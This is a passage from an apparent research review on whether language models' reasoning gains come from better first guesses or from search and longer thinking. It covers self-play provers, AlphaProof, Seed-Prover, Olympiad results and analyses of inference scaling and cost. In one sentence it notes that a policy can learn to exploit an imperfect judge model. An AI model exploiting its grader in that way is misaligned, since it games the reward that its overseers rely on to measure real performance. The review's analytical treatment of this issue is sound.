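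The gain also depended on the verifier. On the 2025 AIME, where no unit tests exist, Qwen3-8B solved 20.9% of problems in one attempt. With the updating method, it reached 28.4% when it scored its own answers, 32.3% with a 7-billion-parameter scoring model, and 36.2% with GPT-5 as the scorer. The policy and search were the same with all three scorers, so the gap of nearly eight points between self-scoring and GPT-5 came from better scoring.

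Jiao and colleagues tried carrying the update over from one problem to the next, which would be a step towards lasting improvement, but accuracy on LiveCodeBench fell from 49.7% to 44.3%. Learning from one problem apparently interfered with solving others. AlphaZero avoids this by training on positions from many games at once.

### What open-ended self-improvement would require

Open-ended self-improvement would require a model to keep finding problems just beyond its ability, check its attempts reliably, and learn from them so that its first guesses improve. Its scores on unseen problems would have to keep rising over many rounds, with no new human data and no stronger model to copy. It would also have to solve problems that its starting version fails even with very many samples, since a model can improve for a while just by producing its rare successes more often. AlphaGo Zero did all this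 within Go, starting from random play.

No study described here shows a language model that keeps getting better at reasoning by learning from its own search or self-play. STaR ran out of questions it could solve, and R-Zero's answer keys became less accurate with every round. rStar-Math ran for four rounds on a fixed set of problems with help from a larger model. Tree search during reinforcement learning improves the first guess by only a point or two over ordinary training.

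*Absolute Zero* comes closest, because Python can check any number of puzzles and remains just as reliable as the model improves. Its weakness is the choice of puzzles. If the model is rewarded only for difficulty, it can keep proposing variations on one awkward kind of program, and solving them may not make it better at anything else. In Go, by contrast, every improvement by the opponent exposes a weakness that matters for winning. Molfetta and colleagues cite later systems designed to create similar pressure. OpenSIR also rewards the proposer for variety, while SCOPE extends self-play to open-ended tasks and uses a judge model to grade the answers. The judge, however, brings back the problem of an imperfect verifier, which the model can learn to exploit.

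## Mathematical Olympiads and formal proof: results from complete systems

In mathematics, developers can replace a judge model with a proof checker, which is far harder to fool. Several groups have built complete systems around proof checkers, and others have used language models that write proofs in ordinary language. Nearly all of these groups changed the model, the training and the search together, so the scores can't be used to tell how much each part contributed.

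### What Lean checks

A Lean proof is a series of commands called tactics, such as "use induction on $n$" or "simplify both sides". Lean keeps a list of goals, the statements that remain to be proved. Each tactic either changes the list or fails with an error. Once the list is empty, a small program called the kernel checks the whole proof against the rules of logic.

The kernel rejects any proof with a gap, however convincing the argument looks, so $f = 0$ in the formula for an imperfect verifier.

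The weak points are outside the kernel. In *NanoProof*, a paper describing an open-source theorem prover, Kripner and Straka (2026) report that Lean REPL, which lets other software send tactics to Lean, accepted some invalid proofs. They therefore exported every proof their system found as standalone Lean code and checked it again.

Translation errors are harder to catch, because the kernel checks the proof only against the formal statement, not the original problem. For example, Lean defines any number divided by zero as 0, so the statement that $x \cdot (1/x) = 1$ for every nonzero $x$ becomes false if the translator leaves out "nonzero". Other errors can make a hard problem trivial. More attempts don't help, since they all try to prove the same wrong statement. ByteDance's *Seed-Prover 1.5* (2025) reports significant translation errors in CombiBench, a published set of combinatorics problems.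 Its developers also removed several mistranslated statements from a set of problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős.

Even a perfect check is of little use if the policy rarely writes a correct proof. *LEAP* (2026) introduces a set of 60 Olympiad-style problems that Lean experts translated by hand. With 128 attempts per problem, Gemini 3.1 Pro proved six of the 30 basic problems (20%) and one of the 30 advanced ones (3.3%). It did substantially better when it could write proofs in ordinary language. A formal prover therefore needs both mathematical ideas and skill in writing Lean, and a low score can reflect a lack of either.

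### How AlphaProof searches

DeepMind announced AlphaProof in July 2024 and published its method in *Nature* in November 2025. Its proof network takes the current goals as input and outputs a policy over tactics and a value estimate. Chen and Jiang (2026), in *Lectures on AI for Mathematics*, report that the network has 30 billion parameters. *Formal Conjectures* (2026), which tested a slightly updated version, gives 3 billion, and is probably the better source because its researchers ran the system.

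The network first learned from hundreds of billions of tokens of code and mathematical text, then from human-written Lean proofs, and finally from its own successful proofs. Its search works like AlphaZero's and uses a rule similar to PUCT to choose which tactics to explore. The difference is that Lean runs each proposed tactic immediately, and the search discards those that fail.

Proofs differ from games because one step can create several goals. Induction, for example, produces a base case and an inductive step, and the prover has to complete both. Any one successful tactic is enough to prove a goal, but if that tactic creates several new goals, all of them need proofs. Kripner and Straka, whose search closely follows AlphaProof's, define the reward as minus the depth of the finished proof tree. If a tactic creates goals that need $d_1, d_2, \ldots$ further steps, the value of choosing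 it is

$$V = -(1 + \max_i d_i).$$

If a proof has two goals that need 3 and 8 steps, its value is −9. Chen and Jiang explain that the search works first on the goal with the worst estimate because the longest branch determines the value of the whole proof.

Handling a proof's goals separately can save a lot of work. Suppose a proof has two goals, and the system has a 10% chance of proving each on any try. If it has to prove both in the same attempt, it succeeds 1% of the time. Even if it abandons an attempt as soon as the first goal fails, it needs an average of 110 tries at individual goals. A system that keeps its proof of one goal while it works on the other needs an average of only 20.

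AlphaProof runs one search per theorem and commits to nothing until it has a complete proof, whereas a game program has to commit to each move before it sees the reply. AlphaProof can also return to an earlier position and sample new tactics. This helps because a search limited to the policy's first few suggestions can't succeed if they are all bad.

Kripner and Straka measured some of the ways such a search wastes effort. In one run, the policy sampled duplicate tactics at 32% of positions, leaving fewer distinct tactics to try, and 18% of otherwise valid tactics led back to a goal already on the same path. Forcing more variety in the first token of each tactic improved the search slightly without changing the policy. With 16 simulations per problem, accuracy rose by two percentage points on the validation half of MiniF2F, a set of 488 problems from olympiads and undergraduate courses.

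### Training on translated problems and on variants

According to Chen and Jiang, a Gemini model translated about a million problems into some 80 million Lean statements for AlphaProof. The translations didn't have to be faithful, because a mistranslated problem is still a statement that AlphaProof can try to prove or disprove. A separate program prioritised statements that AlphaProof had not yet solved or could solve only sometimes, and allotted more search to those AlphaProof kept failing to solve.

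The network then trained on the proofs and disproofs that the search found, as in expert iteration. Chen and Jiang report that AlphaProof needed fewer search steps for the same problems as training went on. This suggests that the network had learned to make better first guesses from some of what the search found, much as in Hex.

For the hardest problems, AlphaProof also trains at test time. A language model writes variants of the target problem, including simpler cases, generalisations and analogous problems. AlphaProof then repeats its loop of search and training on the variants and the target until it finds a proof. In 2023, azsantosk complained that existing systems never tried smaller problems first, which AlphaProof does automatically. Jiao and colleagues' programming system also updated its policy while working on a single problem, but AlphaProof practises on related problems as well.

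Test-time training makes the first guess harder to separate from search. It counts as search under the definition used so far, because it uses extra computation before the system answers. But it works by improving the policy, so the network that finds the proof makes better first guesses than it did before the training.

Kripner and Straka estimate that translation took about 100,000 TPU-days and the main training 80,000, where a TPU is one of Google's AI chips. Test-time training took about 500 TPU-days per problem. Chen and Jiang describe it as several TPU-days, but *Seed-Prover 1.5* also gives about 500. *Formal Conjectures* gives 0.8 TPU-hours for a single tree search of 16,000 simulations without training. The chips may differ, but 500 TPU-days is about 15,000 times as much. Nearly all the computation at test time therefore goes into repeating the loop, not into one long search for the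 target's proof.

### The silver-level result of 2024

Google DeepMind's *AI achieves silver-medal standard solving International Mathematical Olympiad problems* (2024) reports that AlphaProof and a geometry system, AlphaGeometry 2, solved four of that year's six problems. They scored 28 points out of 42, one short of gold. The mathematicians Timothy Gowers and Joseph Myers graded the proofs. AlphaProof solved two algebra problems and one number theory problem, including the hardest problem in the contest, which only five of the 609 contestants solved. Neither system solved either of the two combinatorics problems.

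The systems worked under easier conditions than the contestants. People translated the problems into formal language by hand, and the systems took up to three days on some of them, while students had two sessions of four and a half hours. However, AlphaProof had to find the answers itself before proving them correct. The result shows that a search guided by a learned policy could find difficult proofs, but not that it could do so in contest time.

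AlphaGeometry 2 solved its problem within 19 seconds of receiving the formal version. It could solve 83% of the Olympiad geometry problems from the previous 25 years, compared with 53% for its predecessor. The developers trained its language model on about ten times as much artificial data, made its deduction program about a hundred times faster, and let its search trees share results. These changes improved both the first guess and the search, so we can't tell how much of the 30-point gain came from each.

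### Provers that write their own conjectures

AlphaProof's main training used problems that people had written. Dong and Ma's Self-play Theorem Prover, or STP (2025), generates some of its own, using one language model in two roles. As conjecturer, the model proposes new theorems, which *Bourbaki* (2025) describes as just beyond the prover's present ability. As prover, it tries to prove these conjectures and a set of existing theorems, and trains on the proofs that Lean accepts. The conjecturer learns to propose theorems that the current prover can barely prove, so the problems should get harder as the prover improves.

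The conjecturer and prover cooperate, unlike opponents in Go. *A Theoretical Framework for Self-Play Theorem Proving Algorithms* (2026) notes that most theory about self-play covers opponents, so it doesn't establish when a conjecturer will help a prover reach new theorems. Like the proposer in *Absolute Zero*, a conjecturer can keep earning rewards from difficult variations on one subject. *LeanConjecturer* (2025) reports this problem in STP, whose conjectures tended to cluster around a few topics even when the starting theorems were varied. Training could also become unstable as the mixture of problems changed.

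STP is evidence that a conjecturing loop can run with a reliable checker. However, it solved very few problems on PutnamBench, a set of formalized problems from the Putnam, a North American undergraduate contest. *A Minimal Agent for Automated Theorem Proving* (2026) reproduces the benchmark's January 2026 leaderboard, which lists these results out of 672 problems.

| System | Budget per problem | Solved |
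|---|---|---|
| STP | 3,200 attempts | 8 |
| GPT-5 | One attempt with ten tool calls | 28 |
| Goedel-Prover-V2 | 184 attempts | 86 |
| Hilbert | 1,840 attempts on average | 462 |
| Seed-Prover 1.5 | 10 days on an H20 chip | 581 |
| Aleph Prover, $100 limit | $23 on average | 500 |
| Aleph Prover, $400 limit | $54 on average | 637 |
| Aleph Prover, $1,400 limit | $68 on average | 668 |

Goedel-Prover-V2 solved more than ten times as many problems as STP with about a seventeenth of the attempts. Better policies must account for much of this, though the attempts are not equivalent, since Goedel-Prover-V2 writes a chain of thought in each one. The three Aleph entries come closer to isolating the effect of search. Raising the spending limit from $100 to $400 added 137 solved problems, and raising it to $1,400 added another 31, assuming all three entries used the same models. According to *Numina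 Fuse* (2026), five provers had reported solving all 672 problems by 30 September 2026. The problems come from past contests and many have public solutions, so some of this success may come from recall.

### What improved in Seed-Prover 1.5

ByteDance's Seed-Prover 1.5 combines three language models. The first writes a proof in ordinary language, and the second turns it into a Lean sketch, whose main argument depends on several unproved lemmas (smaller results). The third, the agentic prover, tries to prove or disprove each lemma using Lean, a search of Lean's mathematics library and Python. If it can do neither, the system breaks the lemma down in the same way. If it disproves a lemma, the second model revises the sketch. Lean checks that the sketch would be a valid proof if the lemmas were true, so the system can keep every lemma it has proved.

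The agentic prover learned by reinforcement learning, with the result of Lean's proof check as the reward. Over more than 1,000 training steps, its success rate on training problems rose from about 50% to nearly 90%, and its accuracy on 200 PutnamBench problems also rose. The average attempt shrank from about 28,000 tokens to 17,000, and tool calls fell from about 15 to 10. An attempt ends when it finds a proof, so a higher success rate by itself shortens the average attempt. In R1-Zero's results, accuracy and length rose together. Here, longer thinking can't explain the gains, so they are clearer evidence that the policy improved.

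The model could not prove some of the training problems directly, but it could prove them after reading a summary of its own failed attempts. The developers kept these problems and trained the model to solve them without the summary, in effect teaching it to do on the first attempt what had previously taken several.

The published results cover three useful combinations.

| System | PutnamBench problems solved, of 660 |
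|---|---|
| Seed-Prover 1.0 with its medium-sized search workflow | 331 |
| Seed-Prover 1.5, agentic prover only | 359 |
| Seed-Prover 1.5, complete system | 581 |

The new agentic prover alone did better than the old system with its search, and the complete workflow then solved 222 more problems. Without a result for the old prover alone, we can't tell how much the workflow depends on the better prover. The second row also includes some search, because the agent could make up to eight linked attempts in each of eight runs. The workflow also used a separate model that was good at proofs in ordinary language. The system solved 11 of the 12 problems from the 2025 Putnam within nine hours, and because those problems were new, it could not have seen their solutions.

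Other provers also gain from an outside model that plans the proof. Kripner and Straka report that BFS-Prover-V2 solved 86.1% of the MiniF2F test problems on its own and 95.1% when Gemini 2.5 Pro planned for it. Planning changes how the system combines its steps, but Gemini also contributes mathematical knowledge, so this gain doesn't come purely from search either.

More elaborate search isn't always the best use of a fixed budget. *OProver* (2026) compared making more separate attempts with spending more rounds revising each one based on Lean's feedback, under the same total budget. On PutnamBench, where a single chain (an attempt and its revisions) succeeded only 5% to 11% of the time, running fewer chains with more revision usually did worse. For example, if each chain has an 8% chance of success, eight independent chains have a 49% chance of producing at least one proof, while four have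 28%. For four chains to match eight, the extra revision would have to raise each chain's success rate to about 15%.

### Gold in 2025

In July 2025, experimental language models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind solved the same five of six Olympiad problems, writing their proofs in ordinary language. Google said its model had explored several possible solutions in parallel. OpenAI credited advances in reinforcement learning and in the use of extra computation at test time. Neither announcement included the number of attempts, the method of choosing among them or the amount of computation used, so outsiders can't calculate how much search improved the results.

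Epoch AI argues that the golds showed little new mathematical ability because the problems happened to be either too easy or too hard to reveal it. Evan Chen, a coach of the US team, rated the five solved problems at 25 or below on the MOHS difficulty scale and the sixth at 50. Only one other Olympiad since 2000 had so many problems at 25 or below. AlphaProof had already solved a problem rated 40 in 2024, and Google had announced in May 2025 that Gemini 2.5 Pro Deep Think had solved one rated 30 from the US national olympiad. The 2025 contest had no problem rated between 25 and 50, where a new ability would have shown.

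Models that were already available came fairly close. The testing group MathArena gave Gemini 2.5 Pro four tries at each problem. For each try, the model wrote 32 solutions and judged them against each other in a knockout tournament. It solved the problem rated 25 and earned substantial partial credit on two rated 15. A UCLA professor reported reaching gold level by using the same model in a more elaborate procedure, though nobody had independently verified this when Epoch wrote. Both results suggest much of the progress to gold could come from using an existing model better, as azsantosk expected.

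The models' solution to the first problem also suggests that longer thinking can make up for weak intuition. The problem, the easiest for people, involves covering a triangle of points with lines. A human solver who notices that one line must cover a side of the triangle can reduce the problem to a small case. The models reached the same reduction through paragraphs of algebra. Epoch AI guesses that they lacked the spatial intuition and needed extra thinking time to compensate.

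Epoch AI does consider the models' reliability a real achievement. Each model could submit only one solution per problem, and the five proofs had no logical gaps, although no proof checker could test them. A system that generates many attempts still has to identify a sound one to submit. An OpenAI researcher claimed that the company's model also detected that it had not solved the sixth problem. The company Harmonic solved the same five problems with formal proofs, so the formal and informal approaches reached the same score that year.

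### Claims of perfect scores in 2026

According to *AI catches up with humans to score 100% at top maths contest* (2026), an AFP report in The Straits Times, the Chinese companies Huawei and Xiaohongshu each said that their systems had scored full marks on the problems from the 2026 Olympiad in Shanghai. Only seven of the 666 human contestants did so. Xiaohongshu said that the companies received the problems after the human contest, that their systems worked under a time limit without human help, and that the solutions were submitted to the organisers for grading. It also claimed the first perfect score by a language model under the official process.

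AFP also reported a claim by an investor, Deedy Das, that four other systems, from OpenAI, Anthropic, Axiom Math and Moonshot AI, scored 42 out of 42. Jurnalul's *Premieră mondială* (2026) reports that these four were not officially graded and that AI agents based on Anthropic's Claude marked their solutions. Their scores are weaker evidence because an AI marker may miss a gap that a human grader would catch. The account of official grading for Huawei and Xiaohongshu comes from the companies themselves.

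If the scores are right, these systems solved every problem, whereas the gold-level models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind failed on the hardest problem a year earlier. The companies' statements to AFP describe the conditions but not the methods, so they don't show whether the improvement came from better first guesses or more search.

### The outcome of the 2023 bet

azsantosk won his bet in July 2025. He was also right about how people might build a successful system. AlphaProof is close to the analogue of AlphaZero that he had in mind, with search results training the policy that guides the next search. AlphaProof and Seed-Prover 1.5 both keep partial work, and both try smaller problems on the way to hard ones. GPT-5's 28 PutnamBench problems, from one attempt with ten tool calls, also show how little a strong general model may achieve in formal proof without a good procedure around it.

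The evidence gives less support to his claim that the models of 2023 already had good enough intuition or could easily learn it. AlphaProof needed 80,000 TPU-days of training to develop its policy, and Seed-Prover 1.5's agentic prover improved greatly through reinforcement learning. He also expected search to help mainly where a machine can check the results, but OpenAI and Google DeepMind won gold with proofs in ordinary language, which have no such check.

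The commenter who disagreed with him was right that the model's own thinking would have to improve, but expected this to require bigger models. AlphaProof reached silver-medal level with about 3 billion parameters, though it also used an enormous amount of training and search. Its results suggest that a small network can learn good intuition for a narrow subject if it gets enough practice with its work checked.

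These results can't settle which hypothesis is right, because each of the three methods mixes the quality of the first guess with the improvement from further thinking. A long chain of thought contains search, but the policy learns how to write it during training. Parallel attempts help only if the policy sometimes succeeds and the system can recognise when it has, and the companies didn't disclose how many attempts they made. AlphaProof's tree search produced the data used to train its policy, and continued to do so at test time for each hard problem.

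A more direct test would put a language model from 2023 into Seed-Prover 1.5's workflow, and give a model from 2026 only the loop that azsantosk criticised, in which a system writes a full proof, checks it and starts again from scratch. The result would support azsantosk if the old model did well, and the commenter if the new one did. Kripner and Straka raise a related open question, whether small models with tree search can compete with large language models given the same total computation. They released their prover's data, code and weights partly so that other researchers could investigate this. The prover solves 50.8% of the MiniF2F test problems in 16 attempts, after using less than a ten-thousandth of AlphaProof's computation.

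## Comparisons of released models: how much progress comes from longer thinking

Companies rarely publish the experiments that would show how much of a model's improvement comes from a better first guess and how much from longer thinking, but anyone can run a released model, score its answers and count its tokens. A reasoning model trained with reinforcement learning usually scores higher than the model it replaces, but it also writes many times as much. Researchers have tried to estimate how much of the improvement would remain if both models wrote equally long answers. In this section, "first guess" means a single sampled answer at the older model's usual length, except in the experiments on immediate answers.

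### Dividing one gain into two parts

Ord, in *Evidence that Recent AI Gains are Mostly from Inference-Scaling* (October 2025), plotted a reasoning model's accuracy at several thinking budgets against the number of tokens it wrote. With the token axis on a logarithmic scale, the points lay close to a straight line. He then marked the older model at its own token count and measured how far it fell below the line. Call the line $L(T)$, the older model's accuracy $A_{\text{old}}$ and its token count $T_0$, and let $T_1$ be the token count of the reasoning model's longest setting. The total gain is then

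$$\underbrace{L(T_0) - A_{\text{old}}}_{\text{gain at equal length}} + \underbrace{L(T_1) - L(T_0)}_{\text{gain from longer thinking}}.$$

The reasoning model was Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 3.7. Ord assumed that its base was the October 2024 version of Claude Sonnet 3.5.

| Test | Gain at equal length | Gain from longer thinking | Share from longer thinking |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH level 5 | 6 points | 28 points | 82% |
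| GPQA Diamond, PhD-level science questions | 9 points | 15 points | 63% |
| OTIS Mock AIME, a practice contest | 4 points | 45 points | 92% |

The longer chains cost up to 30 times as much per question on MATH and over ten times as much on GPQA Diamond. The 92% share attributed to longer thinking on the mock AIME is probably too high. The older model scored close to zero, where a realistic curve would flatten out but a straight line keeps falling. The straight line therefore understates the gain at equal length. Ord reports that longer thinking still accounts for most of the gain if any S-shaped curve is used instead.

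### Why Ho and Berg found an even split

Two months earlier, Anson Ho and Arden Berg of Epoch AI had used the same data in *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models* and estimated a roughly even split. They measured progress as a compute-equivalent gain, which is how many times more pre-training computation the older model would have needed to match the newer model's score. Pre-training is the stage in which a model learns to predict text. To estimate this gain, they fitted a curve relating pre-training compute to scores within one family of models, then read off the compute that corresponds to the reasoning model's score. For the Claude models, the central estimate was about tenfold, with a range from no gain to a hundredfold.

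Ho and Berg compared Sonnet 3.5 to Sonnet 3.7 with extended thinking off, and attributed the improvement to training. They attributed any further improvement with extended thinking on to longer thinking. But even with extended thinking off, Sonnet 3.7 wrote two to three times as many tokens as Sonnet 3.5. Their method attributes the benefit of those extra tokens to training, while Ord's attributes it to longer thinking.

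A rough calculation suggests that this explains most of the disagreement. On Ord's line for MATH, a thirtyfold increase in length adds 28 points, or about 19 points for each tenfold increase, so writing 2.5 times as much adds about 7.5 points. Moving those points from length to training changes the split from 6 points for training and 28 for length to about 13.5 and 20.5. The same adjustment gives about 15 and 9 on GPQA Diamond and 16 and 33 on the mock AIME. Training's share then averages about 45% across the three benchmarks. An exact match is unlikely because Ho and Berg divided multiples of compute, while Ord divided percentage points.

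Ord's method is better for separating the first guess from further thinking because it holds length fixed. Ho and Berg listed the extra tokens as a weakness of their estimate.

### What outsiders can't see

Ord's division leaves out the case where the older model writes 30 times as much. Sonnet 3.5 might have gained very little from the extra tokens, because it had not learned to use them. The 28-point gain on MATH therefore needed both the new training and the extra tokens, and Ord describes the training as having unlocked the longer chains. Reading his result as "82% search and 18% better policy" would leave out that the gain from search depended on the training.

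The choice of base model for comparison is also a guess. Anthropic described Sonnet 3.7 with thinking off as an upgraded version of Sonnet 3.5, which could include changes unrelated to reasoning. Ord points out that any such changes would make the contribution of reinforcement learning at equal length even smaller than 6 points. The base model for OpenAI's o3 is less certain still, since Ho and Berg consider both GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 plausible. DeepSeek's models don't offer a clean comparison either, because DeepSeek-V3 had already learned partly from an early version of the reasoning model R1.

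Companies sometimes publish results for different models at amounts of compute that don't overlap. Forethought's *Inference Scaling & the Log-x Chart* (2025) gives the example of OpenAI's scores for o1 and o3 on ARC-AGI, a set of visual puzzles that people find easy. The lowest o3 setting used over ten times as much compute as the lowest o1 setting, and the highest o3 setting used over a thousand times as much. OpenAI had also fine-tuned that version of o3 for the test. Without results at a shared compute budget, nobody could tell how much better o3 was when both models thought for the same length.

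Token counts can also mislead, because models write more on problems that are hard for them. In *Theory-Scale Auto-Formalization of Logic for Computer Science* (2026), Claude Opus 4.6 typically used four to six times as many reasoning tokens on the items it failed as on those it passed. Comparing different problems would therefore make longer thinking look harmful. Running the same problems at several settings, as in Ord's data, avoids most of this distortion.

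### One model at several effort settings

Many models released in 2026 let the user choose how much effort the model puts into thinking, and some let the user switch thinking off. The weights are the same at every setting, so differences in results between settings can't come from a different base model. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) reports these results for the larger of its two models.

| Test | Thinking off | High | Max |
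|---|---|---|---|
| HMMT February 2026, contest mathematics | 31.7% | 94.0% | 95.2% |
| Apex, very hard mathematics | 0.4% | 27.4% | 38.3% |
| GPQA Diamond | 72.9% | 89.1% | 90.1% |
| SimpleQA-Verified, factual questions | 45.0% | 46.2% | 57.9% |
| SWE Verified, software bugs | 73.6% | 79.4% | 80.6% |

Thinking adds over 60 points in contest mathematics but only 7 on software bugs. One likely reason is that the model can run commands and read the results for up to 500 steps on each bug, so it does a lot of trial and error even with thinking off. Going from High to Max adds 11 points on Apex, where the model has plenty of room to improve, but almost nothing on HMMT, where it already scores 94%.

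Even with thinking off, DeepSeek asked the model to reason step by step on mathematics problems, so those scores don't measure immediate answers. The context was limited to 8,000 tokens, compared with 128,000 for High and 384,000 for Max, and some of the low scores may come from answers that reached the limit. DeepSeek also penalised length less when it trained the Max mode, and it gave the larger model a different prompt for mathematics at Max.

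Scores with thinking off are also a poor guide to which network is stronger. DeepSeek's smaller model beat the larger one on HMMT with thinking off, 40.8% to 31.7%, but scored slightly lower at the High setting, 91.9% to 94.0%. Scores with thinking off may depend heavily on how the developers trained that mode.

The benefit of longer thinking also varies in other models. In *Competence-Based Evaluation of Logical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026), switching GPT-5.4 from no reasoning effort to low effort raised its accuracy on a logic task by 20.6 points. Medium and high effort helped mainly on larger problems, where low effort began to fail. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) reports that accuracy and output length both rose steadily with the effort setting. But *To Think or Not To Think, That is The Question* (2026) found no significant change from extra effort on two tests of reasoning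 about other people's beliefs and intentions.

Extra thinking can also use up steps that the model needs for acting. *CLASHarness* (2026) tested ten commercial models on computer tasks with a limit of 20 steps. Raising reasoning effort from low to high helped five of them, made no clear difference to four and harmed one. Gemini 3.5 Flash's score fell from 13.5% to 3.0% because it kept repeating its reasoning and hit the step limit in 92% of its failed rounds.

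The names of reasoning-effort settings mean different things at different companies. In *Can LLMs in Draft-Verify-Revise Pipelines Resolve Deictic Ambiguity?* (2026), Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.2 used an average of 1,076 and 7,611 reasoning tokens per trial, respectively, at their top settings. A table that lists both models at "maximum effort" therefore compares very different amounts of thinking.

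### Answers with no written reasoning

A stricter test of the first guess allows no written reasoning. In December 2025, the researcher Ryan Greenblatt measured how well models answer mathematics problems immediately. He estimated that Claude Opus 4.5 correctly answers half of the problems that would take a person about 3.5 minutes. A language model estimated the human times, so the 3.5-minute figure is uncertain. Comparisons between models are more reliable because they all use the same time estimates.

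According to Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026), this ability to reason without writing appears to be growing exponentially. Epoch AI doesn't think reinforcement learning is driving the growth, and suggests that it may require larger models. If larger models are improving the first guess, Ord's comparison could not show that effect, because he chose two models that he believed had the same base.

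Greenblatt also found that models scored higher when he repeated the problem or added filler tokens, which carry no information about the answer. *Prompt Repetition Improves Non-Reasoning LLMs* (Leviathan, Kalman and Matias, 2025) explains why repetition can help. A language model reads from left to right, so it processes the start of a prompt without information from the words that follow. When the prompt is repeated, the model can use the whole first copy to process every word in the second. Across seven models and a range of tests, repetition significantly improved results in 47 of 70 comparisons and never significantly worsened them. On one task, finding the 25th name in a list of 50, it raised Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite's score from 21% to 97%. Repetition made little difference when the models reasoned step by step, perhaps because they often began by restating the question.

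Leviathan and colleagues also padded the prompts with full stops to the same length, but this didn't help. Their models dated from early 2025 or before. *Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought* (2026) tested newer models on arithmetic, with the numbers from 1 to 100 as filler. Many improved, including Claude Opus and Gemini 3 models, but GLM-5 showed no significant gain. GPT-5.5 had almost no room to improve on four-digit multiplication, where it went from 98.5% to 100%. The results are consistent with newer models having gained the ability to benefit from filler, but they don't prove it, because the two papers used different tasks and filler.

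Filler gives the network more positions at which to compute but no more sequential steps, because information still passes through the same fixed number of layers. A written chain of reasoning adds sequential steps because the network feeds each new token back into its first layer. *Ceiling of a Task* (He, Fan and colleagues, 2026) proves that on tasks where the number of sequential steps grows with the input, neither filler nor restating the question can raise accuracy above a ceiling set by the network's fixed depth. That depth can still be enough for short arithmetic problems.

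These results make the immediate answer a less clear baseline. A model that reads 100 filler tokens before answering does extra computation without writing anything, and this counts as search under the definition used so far. Repetition is harder to classify because it adds computation but also corrects a limitation in how the model reads. An immediate-answer score is therefore meaningful only alongside the exact prompt, and a plain prompt may underestimate what the network can do without a chain of thought.

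### From one reasoning model to the next

Ord's split describes the first move from an ordinary model to a reasoning model. His *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?* (2025) examines what further training adds. In OpenAI's launch chart for o1, a hundredfold increase in inference compute raised accuracy on the AIME from about 20% to 80%, while a hundredfold increase in reinforcement learning compute raised it from about 33% to 66%. The gain from training was about half as large, so going from 20% to 80% through training alone would take a 10,000-fold increase. A later chart covering o1 and o3 is consistent with this, with accuracy rising from 26% to 88% over a 10,000-fold increase in training compute.

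OpenAI trained o3 with about ten times as much reinforcement learning as o1, and o3 matched o1's scores with about a third of the tokens. On a test where ten times as much thinking adds 30 points, o3 would score about 14 points higher than o1 when both use the same number of tokens. The gain at equal length between two reasoning models can therefore be larger than the 4 to 9 points Ord found for the first reasoning model. Some of the gain may come from a different base model or other changes that OpenAI has not disclosed.

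Ord argues that such gains will soon require too much compute. Early increases in reinforcement learning added little to total training compute because they started from a tiny fraction of it. Once reinforcement learning uses as much compute as pre-training, as xAI suggested it did for Grok 4, another tenfold increase multiplies the total by 5.5. Ord estimates that an improvement like the one from GPT-3 to GPT-4 would take a millionfold increase in reinforcement learning compute. This assumes that 100 times more pre-training is worth 1,000 times more inference, for which he cites Jones's work on Hex and a later study. But Jones found that ten times more training was worth about 15 times more inference, so 100 times more would be worth about 225 times more. That would lower Ord's estimate to about a 50,000-fold increase, which is still far from feasible.

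Epoch AI replied that the data are too limited for strong conclusions, since Ord read his slopes from a few points on charts whose details OpenAI has not released. Better training methods can also change the slope. Epoch AI cites one method that improved more than twice as fast as GRPO, though at a much smaller scale than o1 or o3. Doubling the slope for reinforcement learning would reduce the estimated 10,000-fold increase to a hundredfold one.

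In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, the UK's AI Security Institute compared model generations more directly (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026). The researchers gave three generations of Claude Opus and three of GPT-5 the same tools, instructions and token limits, and added older data from cybersecurity tests. They counted a task as within a model's reach if at least two independent runs solved it. Later models had more tasks within reach on all six benchmarks in this analysis, and on five of the six they also solved those tasks more reliably. They used fewer tokens per solved task on only four, with no clear reduction on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, or on Humanity's Last Exam, which tests expert knowledge.

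Newer models do better at an equal budget, so recent progress can't come only from longer thinking. But their advantage is often clearest at large budgets. On FrontierMath, the two oldest models stopped improving early, while the later ones generally kept improving as the budget grew. If newer models make better use of long chains, their gain at equal length depends on the length chosen for the comparison. Ord used the older model's short length, where such an advantage would hardly appear.

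The benefit of a higher token limit varied widely. Raising the limit from 1 million to 10 million tokens added an average of 11.7 points on FrontierMath, though the test had only 12 problems. Raising it from about 16 million to 30 million added 0.3 points on SWE-Bench Pro, a set of software tasks. The models could submit repeatedly, and a run counted as a success if any submission was right, so these scores are closer to coverage than to the accuracy of a single final answer.

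McFadyen and colleagues also divided a fixed budget among ten shorter runs. On all five main benchmarks, newer models tended to gain less from the split than older ones. On FrontierMath, the newest models did worse with ten short runs than with one long one. This suggests that models have become better at using a long chain of reasoning to correct and extend their own work, and that independent attempts can't substitute for this.

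### Does longer thinking make progress too expensive?

Ord's findings matter commercially because a company pays for training once but pays for thinking every time someone asks a question. Redwood Research's *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"* (2026) objects that total spending per task is the wrong measure. Suppose it costs $10 to have an agent do a job that a person would do for $100. If its successor does a $400 job for $40, it uses four times as much compute but still costs a tenth as much as the person. If the successor costs $40 on the original $100 job, its cost has risen to 40% of the person's, and another fourfold increase would make the person cheaper.

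Redwood Research would call only the second case inference scaling. It suspects that most progress in 2025 was the first case, with exceptions such as some of the advances behind the Olympiad golds. The post's charts use invented data to illustrate the idea, so they are not evidence for this view.

*Are the Costs of AI Agents Also Rising Exponentially?* (Ord, December 2025) had already tried to measure something close to this. It used a chart from METR to divide the cost of running an agent on a task by the hours the task takes a person. At their most economical, the agents ranged from 40 cents an hour for Grok 4 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet to $40 for o3, compared with $120 for a human engineer. The rates were much higher at the longest tasks the agents could manage, where their performance levelled off, reaching $13 an hour for Grok 4 and $350 for o3.

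Ord called this moderate evidence that hourly costs are rising exponentially as agents take on longer tasks. It is weaker evidence of a trend over time, because he didn't plot costs against release dates, and he suspected that METR's estimated prices for OpenAI's models were too high. Grok 4 also had the same best rate as Claude 3.5 Sonnet despite being much newer, which fits Redwood Research's account better. A commenter on Redwood Research's post suggested checking whether the cost of completing tasks is doubling faster than their length. This would require the lowest cost at which each model reaches its best performance, but METR told Ord that its total spending often goes well beyond that point.

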